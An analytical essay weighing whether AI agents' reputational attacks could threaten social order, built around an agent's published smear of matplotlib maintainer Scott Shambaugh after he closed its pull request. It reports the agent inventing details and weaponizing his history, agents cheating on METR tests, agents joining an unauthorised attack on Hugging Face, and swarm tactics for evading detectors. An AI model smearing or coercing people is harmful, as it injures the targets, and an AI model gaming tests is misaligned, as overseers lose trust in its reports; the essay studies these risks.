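# Could reputational attacks by misaligned AI agents become a serious threat to social order?

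## The attack on Scott Shambaugh and the prediction he drew from it

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an account on a code-hosting site, that takes many steps without a person approving each one. The agent's operator, meaning the person who set it up, gave it accounts and instructions, and could switch it off, was unknown at the time. The article seems to have done Shambaugh little harm, but he predicted that attacks like it would become a serious threat to social order within another generation or two.

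A reputational attack means publishing, or threatening to publish, damaging claims about a named person to punish them or change what they do. The term includes blackmail and smears made without any demand. An agent is misaligned when it pursues a goal or uses a means that its operator and developer did not intend. Calling an agent misaligned does not imply that it has malice or an inner life.

### The rejected code

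Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Users download it about 130 million times a month. Such projects accept code from strangers through pull requests. A contributor copies the project's code, changes the copy, and asks the maintainers to add the change to the official version. The maintainers review the change, discuss it in a public thread, and either merge it or close the request. This makes them gatekeepers whose approval others need, like editors, judges or hiring managers.

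Language models let people write code changes quickly, but reviewing them is still slow. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib responded to a surge of poor contributions by requiring a human to take responsibility for any new code and be able to show that they understand it. At first the trouble came from people pasting in chatbot output. In the weeks before the incident, the maintainers began to see agents submitting code with no person visibly involved, and Shambaugh links this change to the release of OpenClaw and Moltbook about two weeks earlier.

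OpenClaw is free software for running an agent on one's own computer. The operator connects it to a language model, gives it accounts, and may then leave it alone for days. Each agent has a plain-text personality file called SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of a session and may also edit. Moltbook is a social network meant for such agents. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites in a later post, estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of its activity. No company runs the OpenClaw agents centrally, so none can shut them all down. The operator in this case also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

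The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account name crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a commentary named after Shambaugh's post, identifies the agent's submission as pull request 31132, a response to an open issue about a minor gain in speed. The issue was labeled "Good first issue", which maintainers use to set tasks aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than he would have needed to make the change himself, which was worthwhile if a newcomer learned from it. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* also notes that the issue was open only to human contributors.

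Shambaugh closed the request on Tuesday 10 February, citing the requirement that contributions come from people, according to a report by The Register included in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. The quality of the code was not a factor in his decision. The maintainers later reviewed the code and decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth merging, so they would not have accepted it from a human author either.

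### The attack and the apology

On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on the blog its operator had already told it to keep about its work. It then posted a link in the pull request's public thread, with the instruction "Judge the code, not the coder." Shambaugh later used GitHub's activity records to work out that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours after it started.

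The article was right about its central claim, that Shambaugh had closed the request because an agent submitted it. But the agent left out the reasons for the rule and the purpose of the beginner's task, and supplied a motive instead. It searched his record of contributions to the project and used it to accuse him of hypocrisy, arguing that only ego and fear of competition could explain his conduct. It also guessed at his state of mind, and the extracts he reprints include an invented line of inner monologue in which he wonders what his value is if a machine can optimise code. The agent called him insecure and described matplotlib as his "little fiefdom".

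The agent invented other details. Language models often produce false details in the same confident tone as true ones, a fault known as hallucination, and Shambaugh says that the article presented several of these as fact. The agent also searched beyond GitHub for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". It framed the dispute as discrimination, writing of prejudice and asking readers whether people like Shambaugh should decide who gets to contribute. That framing gave strangers with no interest in chart-drawing software a reason to take sides over one closed request.

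None of these moves is new, and a resentful human contributor could have made all of them. But Shambaugh argues that the agent did the research and wrote two posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have.

The second post, also dated 11 February, was titled "Two Hours of War: Fighting Open Source Gatekeeping" and ended with a list of lessons. One was that research is "weaponizable", because a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. Another was that blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour, and the last was to fight back. The list accurately describes the agent's method and is general enough to apply to any maintainer of any project. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by the agent.

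The agent published an apology for its tone almost immediately, by 12 February, but the original article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. In his own account, published the same day, Shambaugh described himself in computer security terms as the target of an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper", meaning someone who controls what enters software that many other programs depend on. He called the sight of angry agents funny and "almost endearing", but said the proper response was terror.

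The operator came forward anonymously several days later and denied having ordered the article or read it before it was published. People disagree about how far to believe this. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have behaved this way on its own, but pointed out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do such things while keeping full control. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

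### What the attack achieved

The attack failed to coerce Shambaugh, who did not back down, and the code stayed out of matplotlib. It also failed to ruin his reputation, at least in the short run. He believes that his reply shaped how most people understood the affair, though he adds "for now".

Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual in his first post, but a day later he wrote in a second that it "has been effective", because about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. Both statements can be true if the first is about his decision and his standing, and the second is about strangers' opinions. The figure of a quarter is his impression of people who chose to comment, and nobody sampled them or checked how many were human. He also reports a more useful pattern, which is that support for the agent came mainly where someone had linked directly to its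 article, and less where readers had seen his account or the full GitHub thread. This suggests that the article persuaded some people who saw nothing else, and that context made it less persuasive.

Shambaugh attributes the support to the effort it takes to check claims. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* identifies the principle he invokes as Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting a false claim takes far more work than making one. He spent hours writing his own refutation on the day of the attack. He had the time to do this, and he had other advantages. He already knew that the author was an agent, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive human might turn up at his door. He had also experimented with similar software, removed his personal details from data brokers, frozen his credit reports, and long been careful about what he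 published under his own name.

### The prediction

These advantages explain the wording of his forecast, that the attack "would be effective today against the right person". Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* and The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* both quote the remark. On this reading, the right person is someone less prepared, or someone with a secret. He asks how many people would send $10,000 to an anonymous account to keep an affair from coming out, and how many would pay to stop a false accusation, perhaps one sent to their family with a fabricated picture. These are examples of blackmail, which the agent that smeared him did not attempt.

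In the other half of his prediction, Shambaugh expects such attacks to threaten social order after another generation or two. He presumably means generations of AI systems, since he expected new versions of these agents to become much more capable within the coming year. If so, he was talking about the next few years, and events can prove him wrong fairly soon.

In his second post, Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism, law and public discourse all assume that a reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy, that an action can be traced to an identifiable person, and that the person can be held accountable for it. Social order in this sense is the working of institutions that rely on reputation, identity and accountability, and his claim does not extend to riots or the fall of governments. He saw an example of accountability working after the attack on him, when the technology magazine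 Ars Technica apologised for printing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, and the magazine had a reputation to protect. An anonymous agent has no such reputation, and anyone can copy or delete it.

The prediction holds only if four claims are all true: agents will attack people unprompted, the attacks will work, defences will not keep up, and the separate harms will add up to social damage. It is easy to overrate a prediction like this, because the four claims together can be unlikely even when each one is likely. For example, if each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent.

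The matplotlib case is the most direct evidence on whether agents will attack unprompted, if the operator told the truth. Shambaugh says the threat is much the same whether a few malicious people steer swarms of agents or badly supervised agents rewrite their own goals. That is surely right for the victim, but the difference matters more for a forecast than he allows. The number of people with a grudge sets some limit on attacks that people order, and courts can punish those people if anyone can find them. Attacks that nobody ordered could multiply with the number of agents in use, including agents whose operators wish no one any harm, and preventing them depends on how developers train agents and how operators supervise them.

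An attack can succeed by making the target give in, by turning other people against him, or by misleading software that reads the web and reports on people, such as a chatbot with search or a tool for screening job applicants. Shambaugh wonders what ChatGPT's answer would be if a future employer asked it to review his application. A human might click through to the thread and see what had happened, but the software might not. An attack that fails to make its target give in, as this one did, could therefore still keep him from getting a job without his ever knowing.

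Shambaugh's claim about defences compares how quickly attacks are becoming easier with how quickly readers, platforms and lawmakers respond. He imagines one person with a hundred agents harming thousands of people, where such a person could once have ruined only a few. He has called for rules that would identify agents, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. He presumably thinks such measures could help, so his prediction is best read as a forecast of what happens if nobody acts in time.

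A single incident can show very little about whether these harms would add up to a threat to social order. Agents could smear a thousand maintainers, each of them unjustly, and projects like matplotlib might still review code much as before. Social order suffers when institutions start to work worse, for example when gatekeepers approve things to avoid trouble, or when employers can no longer tell whether a bad reputation is deserved or manufactured.

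People who accept the whole chain hold the escalation view, which is that today's clumsy attacks are early forms of attacks that will do serious social harm. The opposing limits view is that such attacks will remain a contained nuisance, because persuasion and attention have limits and people will check claims and adapt. Someone who holds the limits view can still expect agents to keep attacking people unprompted.

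## The case that such attacks will become a serious threat

Shambaugh makes most of the argument for the escalation view himself, across his four posts. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. An agent with an ordinary setup has already researched a named person and published an attack on him.
2. The attack was weak because it contained errors of fact, appeared in a single outlet, used no real secrets and soon stopped. These are faults of ability, and the ability of agents is rising.
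3. Attacks are getting cheaper, so private people are becoming worth attacking.
4. An agent has no reputation to lose, so shame and the threat of retaliation do not deter it.
5. Institutions such as hiring and the courts assume that reputations are hard to destroy, and that someone can trace an act to the person behind it.

If all five premises are true, attacks will become more effective and more common, and institutions will be poorly placed to cope with them. The prediction also requires defences to fall behind, which none of the premises directly shows.

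### An ordinary setup

Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write an article like the one about him if asked through their websites. People usually get around such refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to confuse the model, for example by wrapping a request in several layers of role-play. If the attack had needed a jailbreak, few operators would set up an agent likely to repeat it.

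Shambaugh found no sign of one in the personality file that the operator later released. The file, about a page of plain English, calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to champion free speech. It also forbids the agent to leak private information or be an asshole. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, calls this "a very tame configuration". OpenClaw's default file asks agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, so many operators could end up with something similar without meaning harm.

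This evidence is only as good as the anonymous operator's word, and Shambaugh accepts that the released file could be an invention.

### Which weaknesses greater ability would remove

The best-known measure of how quickly agents are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since 2024 the figure had doubled about every 89 days. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its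 current tasks. Agents' abilities have clearly risen fast, but it is not possible to tell from these figures whether they are still rising at the same pace.

A longer time horizon should help an agent with research and sustained campaigns. It is weaker evidence that the resulting accusations would convince anyone, and persuasion experiments are more direct evidence on that question. The matplotlib agent already ran for 59 hours, but it was doing a series of short tasks. A 50% success rate would also be poor for a smear campaign, because one obvious mistake gives the target an easy reply.

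As AI agents become more capable, their factual errors and thin research should diminish more than their other weaknesses. Shambaugh points out that many people have open social media accounts and reuse usernames without realising that software could connect the accounts. A more capable agent might find a real secret this way, if the target has one.

The agent used only one outlet more because of limited access than limited ability. A more capable model with the same blog and GitHub account would have been about as limited unless it opened new ones. Even with one outlet, the article was easy to find. In WTOP News' *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?* (2026), Shambaugh says that a day after the attack, the article was on the first page of Google results for his name.

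The agent's lack of persistence is the hardest limitation to explain by a lack of ability, since it could write two long articles in a day and so could have written many more. The operator reports telling the agent to "act more professional" when it passed on complaints, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else. It seems more likely to have stopped because it was corrected than because it was unable to continue.

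### Swarms of agents

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe what a campaign without these limits might look like in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2026, which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarises in *The New Influence War*. According to that summary, a malicious swarm is a system of persistent agents that pursue shared objectives across platforms, adapt as people respond, and need little human oversight.

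The paper lists five abilities. One person could run thousands of invented personas and change their shared story all at once, while each persona adapts it to its own audience. The agents could map online connections, find receptive communities and write to suit them. They could vary their faces, slang and posting times, making them harder to catch because existing detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. They could constantly test different versions of a message and spread whichever gets the strongest response. And they could keep this up around the clock for long periods, until they were familiar members of the communities they had joined.

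A swarm of agents could mount a more believable attack than the one on Shambaugh. A reader who doubted one angry blog might believe the same charge from a dozen people who seemed unconnected.

Schroeder and colleagues predict harms beyond personal attacks. Swarms of AI agents could create an illusion of majority agreement, feed different groups different versions of events, and fill the web with invented chatter that later models would learn from. As trust fell, some people would retreat into closed groups, and attention would shift towards celebrities and major brands. At the extreme, doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make postponing an election seem acceptable.

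The predicted harm closest to Shambaugh's case is mass harassment. Thousands of personas would abuse a politician, journalist or whistleblower, and the target's family, in what looked like spontaneous public anger. The target might leave public life before anyone showed that the crowd was artificial.

Most of this is a forecast. The paper's evidence covers possible components of a swarm attack, such as cheap and convincing election falsehoods, laboratory experiments in which models shifted deeply held beliefs, and faked media in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India. It includes no example of a working swarm that caused the listed harms.

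The paper's best evidence about a real campaign counts against a serious threat. In 2016 the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a covert operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and argue that language models remove these limits. That is plausible, but the narrow audience suggests another limit, because better writing does not by itself reach people who never see the accounts. Infiltrating communities is presumably meant to solve this, but the paper describes no real campaign in which agents managed it.

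Schroeder and colleagues expect people to keep directing these swarms in the near term while the agents make limited adjustments, and expect the agents to take over more of the work later. Their paper therefore better supports the claim that AI attacks could damage society than the claim that misaligned agents will launch them. It does suggest that large groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their makers gave them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, although that attack was not aimed at anyone's reputation.

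### Cheap attacks and missing deterrents

Shambaugh notes that this level of targeted defamation used to fall mainly on public figures. Lower costs could change that. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000, the sum in Shambaugh's example, and one target in a thousand pays. The expected return is $10 per target. A person who spent a day researching each target would lose money, but if an agent could do the work for $1, threatening everyone whose details it could find would be profitable. These costs and odds are invented, but they show how cheaper research could make blackmail profitable even if very few targets pay.

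This reasoning applies to people who pay for attacks. An agent that attacks someone unprompted need not weigh the cost, and in that case low costs matter because they let people run more agents. Price also cannot be the only thing that has protected private people. Schroeder and colleagues report that private sellers already offer coordinated influence operations at remarkably low cost, yet by Shambaugh's account ordinary people had mostly escaped such treatment, presumably because most of them have no enemy who would bother. An agent that answers a routine refusal with a public attack would remove that protection too.

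People also hold back from publishing smears because they fear losing friends, a job or a lawsuit. Shambaugh argues that nothing comparable restrains an agent. OpenClaw's design adds to the problem because an agent starts each session fresh and relies on its files for memory, so a public scolding will affect later sessions only if those files mention it.

The agent made a related argument in a GitHub comment, writing that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little except add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch the agent off. Operators also have reputations to lose, but this one took care to stay anonymous. The lack of deterrence is therefore most dangerous when nobody can find the person running the agent.

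Shambaugh's claim that institutions assume reputations are hard to destroy is somewhat at odds with his remark that smear campaigns work even against people who have done nothing wrong. People have long been able to ruin each other with lies, and employers and courts have kept functioning. A more defensible premise is that institutions can cope as long as smears are fairly rare and usually have an identifiable author.

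Some institutions are also less exposed than others. Actuarial Review, a magazine by and for actuaries, tentatively supposes that the profession would quickly identify and discipline anyone whose agents wrote its articles or took its exams. Actuaries qualify through years of exams, so the profession knows who its members are. A software project that accepts code from strangers has much less control over who contributes.

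### Better attacks or more attacks

Rising ability mainly affects the quality of each attack, while falling costs, weak deterrence and the ease of producing an attack with an ordinary setup affect the number. The two can change independently, so agents could become capable of devastating attacks but almost never make them, or they could publish thousands of feeble ones. The number matters a great deal if institutions can cope with smears only while they are rare, but there is very little evidence about it.

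The number of unprompted attacks could grow even if agents become much better behaved, because there could be many more agents. Shambaugh wrote in February that the free software behind these agents had already reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If 200,000 agents were running and one in 10,000 attacked somebody each year, there would be 20 attacks a year. If the number of agents then grew a hundredfold, while better training made each agent ten times less likely to attack, there would be 200.

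Nobody knows how often such attacks occur, and one well-documented case is not enough to estimate the rate. The researcher Matias (2026) expects both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common, but he was asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples. When WTOP News raised the prospect of millions of bots doing the same thing, Shambaugh said he could not really answer.

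In December 2025, agents from a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source programmers unwanted "acts of kindness" that wasted their time. Willison (2026) considers the attack on Shambaugh two months later significantly worse, because its purpose was to force through a code change. Two incidents two months apart, involving different agents with different operators, are not enough to show whether agents in general are becoming more harmful.

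### Whether more able agents would behave better

The extrapolation also assumes that agents can become more able without becoming better behaved. The matplotlib case gives some reason to doubt this. The agent's job was to get fixes accepted into scientific software, and attacking a maintainer was a bad way to do it. A more able model might have understood why the task was reserved for beginners and looked for a different task. It might also have given more weight to the rule in its own file against being an asshole.

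Some unprompted attacks are probably mistakes of this kind, which better judgement would prevent. But better judgement could also help an agent recognise when a threat would work. More capable agents might then attack less often but do more harm with each attack.

A model can understand what people want and still not do it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated on its tests while aware that users did not want them to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. These companies are the most able to train good behaviour into their models, so it would be unwise to assume that models will behave well just because they understand what people want.

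Greater ability might still help with oversight. METR detected the cheating by monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and thinks this could also help reveal plans for complex harmful actions. An agent planning a long campaign may have to write out more of its reasoning than one writing an angry post, which would give a monitor more to find.

Monitoring requires someone to set it up, and the operator of MJ Rathbun, the matplotlib agent, usually told it to respond to comments without asking first. Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security whom Shambaugh quotes, argues that OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous, because making it safe removes the freedom that people want from it. The major companies' safeguards also don't cover open models running on home computers, so better oversight would probably reach those companies' own products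 well before it reached an agent like MJ Rathbun.

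## The case that they will stay a limited nuisance

People who hold the limits view can accept that agents will attack people unprompted, and even that they will do so often. They doubt that the attacks will work and that defences will fall behind. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Damaging lies were already cheap to produce. The scarce inputs are attention and readers who want to believe the lie, and better AI creates neither.
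2. Readers discount accusations from a source with no standing, and an unknown agent has none.
3. Targets, journalists and platforms can use the same AI tools as attackers.
4. Institutions adapt after the first few shocks, as they did to photography and film.

If these premises are true, most attacks will reach few readers, convince fewer, and have less effect as people get used to them. Shambaugh's prediction depends on all four of its claims being true, whereas each of these premises would reduce the harm even if the others were false.

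The main defenders of this view are misinformation researchers. Their best-known works predate OpenClaw and are about elections and public opinion, so applying their arguments to an agent that smears a private person goes further than the researchers did.

### Attention and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would raise consumption only if false stories were scarce, or if many people wanted false stories they could not find. They see no evidence for either condition. False stories are rarely behind paywalls, and a great many go unnoticed. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that local demand matters more than access.

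Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better-written falsehoods would change much, because AI can improve reliable content too. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI made both kinds 10 per cent more appealing, that person might read five more reliable articles and a tenth of a misleading article more. They estimate that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misinformation than for reliable content before AI added more misinformation than reliable content to what people read.

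*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, collects measurements that support this view. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers counted television as well, fake news sites made up 0.1 per cent of the media Americans consumed. One per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious sites. The Russian campaign of 2016 had a similarly narrow audience on Twitter. On Facebook it reached as many as 126 million Americans, but its posts made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

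Most of the studies behind these figures identify misinformation by checking websites against a list of untrustworthy ones, so they would probably not count a new blog like MJ Rathbun's. Scientific American also describes a vigorous academic debate about the larger conclusion, in which another commentary in *Nature* called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

Even people who see a message may not change their minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

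By this argument, a thousand attacks by agents would compete for roughly the same amount of attention as one. The article about Shambaugh probably attracted so much interest because it was novel and because he wrote about it himself. Journalists are unlikely to cover the thousandth such article. The main exception is an attack repeated by someone with a large following. Budak and colleagues find that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than they reach directly online.

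### Accusers without standing

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they tend to assume. Simon and Altay draw on the book to explain why persuasion sometimes works very well. For example, people quickly believed the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died because they trust journalists on such matters and the reports agreed. That trust comes largely from journalists' record of competence and reliability, which a new account does not have.

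For the same reason, they argue that the source of a claim matters more than how polished it looks. A low-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can do little to make people trust the person who posts it. Repetition may not help either, since the tendency to believe repeated claims disappears when people distrust the source.

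This partly answers Shambaugh's point that an agent has no reputation to lose. Simon and Altay accept that people who produce misinformation have little to fear from exposure, and therefore gain more from cheap production than newsrooms do. But an anonymous agent also has no reputation to make its accusations credible.

The matplotlib case shows the limits of this protection. Many of the commenters who took the agent's side presumably knew that an agent had written the article. Readers did not have to trust the author to accept the article's complaint about prejudice. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports experiments in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

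An accuser can also gain credibility by getting its claims published in a legitimate news outlet. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. The operation aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, but according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the articles had been appearing since July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI reported it. People directed this campaign, and most of the articles were about relations between the United States and Iran. Still, an AI agent could overcome much of its lack of credibility if it could place a smear in a local newspaper.

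### Tools for defence and time to adapt

AI could make it easier to refute attacks as well as to produce them. A model could have drafted Shambaugh's reply from the public thread in minutes. That would weaken Brandolini's law in cases like his, where a record shows what happened. AI would help much less against an invented affair, because the target would have no such record to cite and would have to prove that something never happened.

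Tests of chatbots before the 2026 midterms suggest a similar divide. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports another audit, in which most of the chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Reliable sources have already published a great deal about voting rules and famous conspiracy theories, but not about a new accusation against an unknown person.

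The argument that institutions will adapt relies mainly on history. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that people have always been able to manipulate photographs and film, and that the institutions that keep news broadly accurate adjusted to both. They add that journalists and fact-checkers now struggle less with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, than with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. They credit this record to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and want those institutions strengthened, so their optimism depends on people continuing to do that work.

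Matplotlib is a small example of adaptation. Its rule about human responsibility kept the agent's code out, but enforcing it provoked the attack. Institutions also had decades to get used to photography, while Shambaugh's forecast covers a few years.

### The alarm about the 2024 elections

People who expect these attacks to remain a limited nuisance can point to a recent alarm that proved exaggerated. Before the 2024 elections, commentators warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote.

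Some of the feared incidents did happen. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Donald Trump shared an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, which she publicly corrected. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact also concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in spreading misinformation, because the people responsible still relied mostly on older techniques such as misrepresented or staged images.

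The 2024 elections were a limited test because campaigns made little use of generative AI. PolitiFact cites a study that found political actors were wary of the technology because they feared a bad reaction from the press and public. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails. The elections show that the predicted surge in AI-generated content did not happen, but they are weaker evidence of what effect it would have had.

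### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a much larger test of AI content. A month before the vote, the warnings had returned, including The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and just under $80 million spent on them. By the last weekend of the campaign, the project had found close to 300 such advertisements and more than $187 million in spending, CNA reports. The comparable spending in 2024 was about $50,000.

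Many of these advertisements attacked a named person. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. More than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), but the Democrats won the elections by a landslide.

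Covert foreign campaigns also did poorly. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied three groups of accounts linked to China and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts on X for several purposes, including influencing the midterms. CNA describes the efforts of Russia, Iran and other countries as apparently minimal overall.

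These results count against the idea that cheap AI content will easily sway the public, but they do not measure the effect of any advertisement. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and an attack can win votes for a candidate who still loses. A victory would not prove that an attack worked either. Ken Paxton won the Texas Republican primary after an advertisement supporting him showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, but other things could easily explain his win. The claim that the advertisements failed to sway voters rests mainly on strategists' judgement and on voters' recollections of finding them fake.

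The Wesleyan researchers' search method may also make AI look less convincing than it is. They found advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visible signs of AI, so realistic fakes with no disclaimer would be the hardest to find. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist interviewed by KPBS, thinks many advertisements failed because they were absurd, and a more capable model could avoid that fault.

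Election results also don't measure damage to trust. A communication researcher interviewed by CNA considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence. KPBS reports that about 61 per cent of Americans worried that deepfakes had affected the election, but some of that worry may come from warnings about AI rather than from the fakes themselves.

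### Voters and private targets

Someone who holds the escalation view can accept nearly all of this and still object that it concerns the wrong kind of target. Voters in Texas had heard about Talarico from many sources, knew his party, and saw messages from both sides, whereas someone who looks up a volunteer programmer may have no opinion of him and find only one article. The election research also measures average effects on large groups, but a smear can badly harm a private person by convincing a single employer.

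This is a strong objection to the argument from attention and demand. Someone who searches for a job applicant's name wants information about that applicant, so the demand already exists. The smear competes only with the other search results, not with all the news on the internet, and the article about Shambaugh soon ranked highly in those results. An article read by 300 people would not show up in the percentages that Budak and colleagues collect, but one of those readers might be deciding whether to hire the person it attacks.

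Some leading defenders of the limits view concede points that support the objection. Simon and Altay write that AI content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates. Most private people probably fit this description. They also accept that the quality of information matters a great deal when deciding guilt in a criminal case, though less in elections. An employer weighing an accusation of misconduct is in some ways closer to a juror than to a voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that generative AI causes real problems, including fake pornography, identity theft and scams, and note that such pornography harms women even if it does not spread widely.

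Less direct evidence exists about little-known people. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of campaign material meant partly to cover minor races, where some people expected AI to have a greater impact, for good or ill. That expectation fits the escalation view's reply, but it was a hypothesis when the researchers began collecting material.

It is reasonable to think that these attacks would do limited damage to a person's standing. Employers can usually weigh an anonymous article against an application, an interview and references. When little else about a target is online, one good reply can also fill the gap, as Shambaugh's did, provided that the target knows about the attack. His reply probably worked better than a politician's would have, because party loyalty didn't affect whom readers believed.

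The reply is also not enough to support the escalation view. It shows how a smear could ruin one person without persuading the public, but smears would threaten social order only if they made institutions work worse. If smears became common, employers might learn to ignore anonymous accusations, much as people learned to ignore most junk mail. That would protect many innocent people, but employers would also ignore some true accusations.

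Blackmail is a harder case for the view that these attacks will stay limited, because it needs no public audience. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that misinformation can affect the world only when people see it. A blackmail threat meets that condition as soon as its target reads it. Competition for attention and the good sense of other readers will not help a target who is too frightened to let others see the accusation.

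## Do agents attack people without being told to?

The matplotlib attack is evidence about how AI agents behave only if the agent itself decided to attack. If the operator ordered the article, the case shows a different problem, which is that a person with a grievance can have software research and write a smear overnight.

Some cases fall between an ordered attack and an unprompted one. An operator might give an agent a combative character and let it choose its own targets, or give it harmless instructions that the agent later rewrites. Nobody ordered an attack in either case, though an operator who wrote the combative character deserves more of the blame.

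### The operator's account

In the statement that Shambaugh reprints, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to look for new projects and check for replies. Most of the operator's messages were only a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?"

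The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could follow events by reading the blog. A post about the rejected code was therefore part of the agent's job. On this account, the agent went beyond its instructions only by attacking the man who rejected the code, so the word "autonomous" overstates how much it did unprompted.

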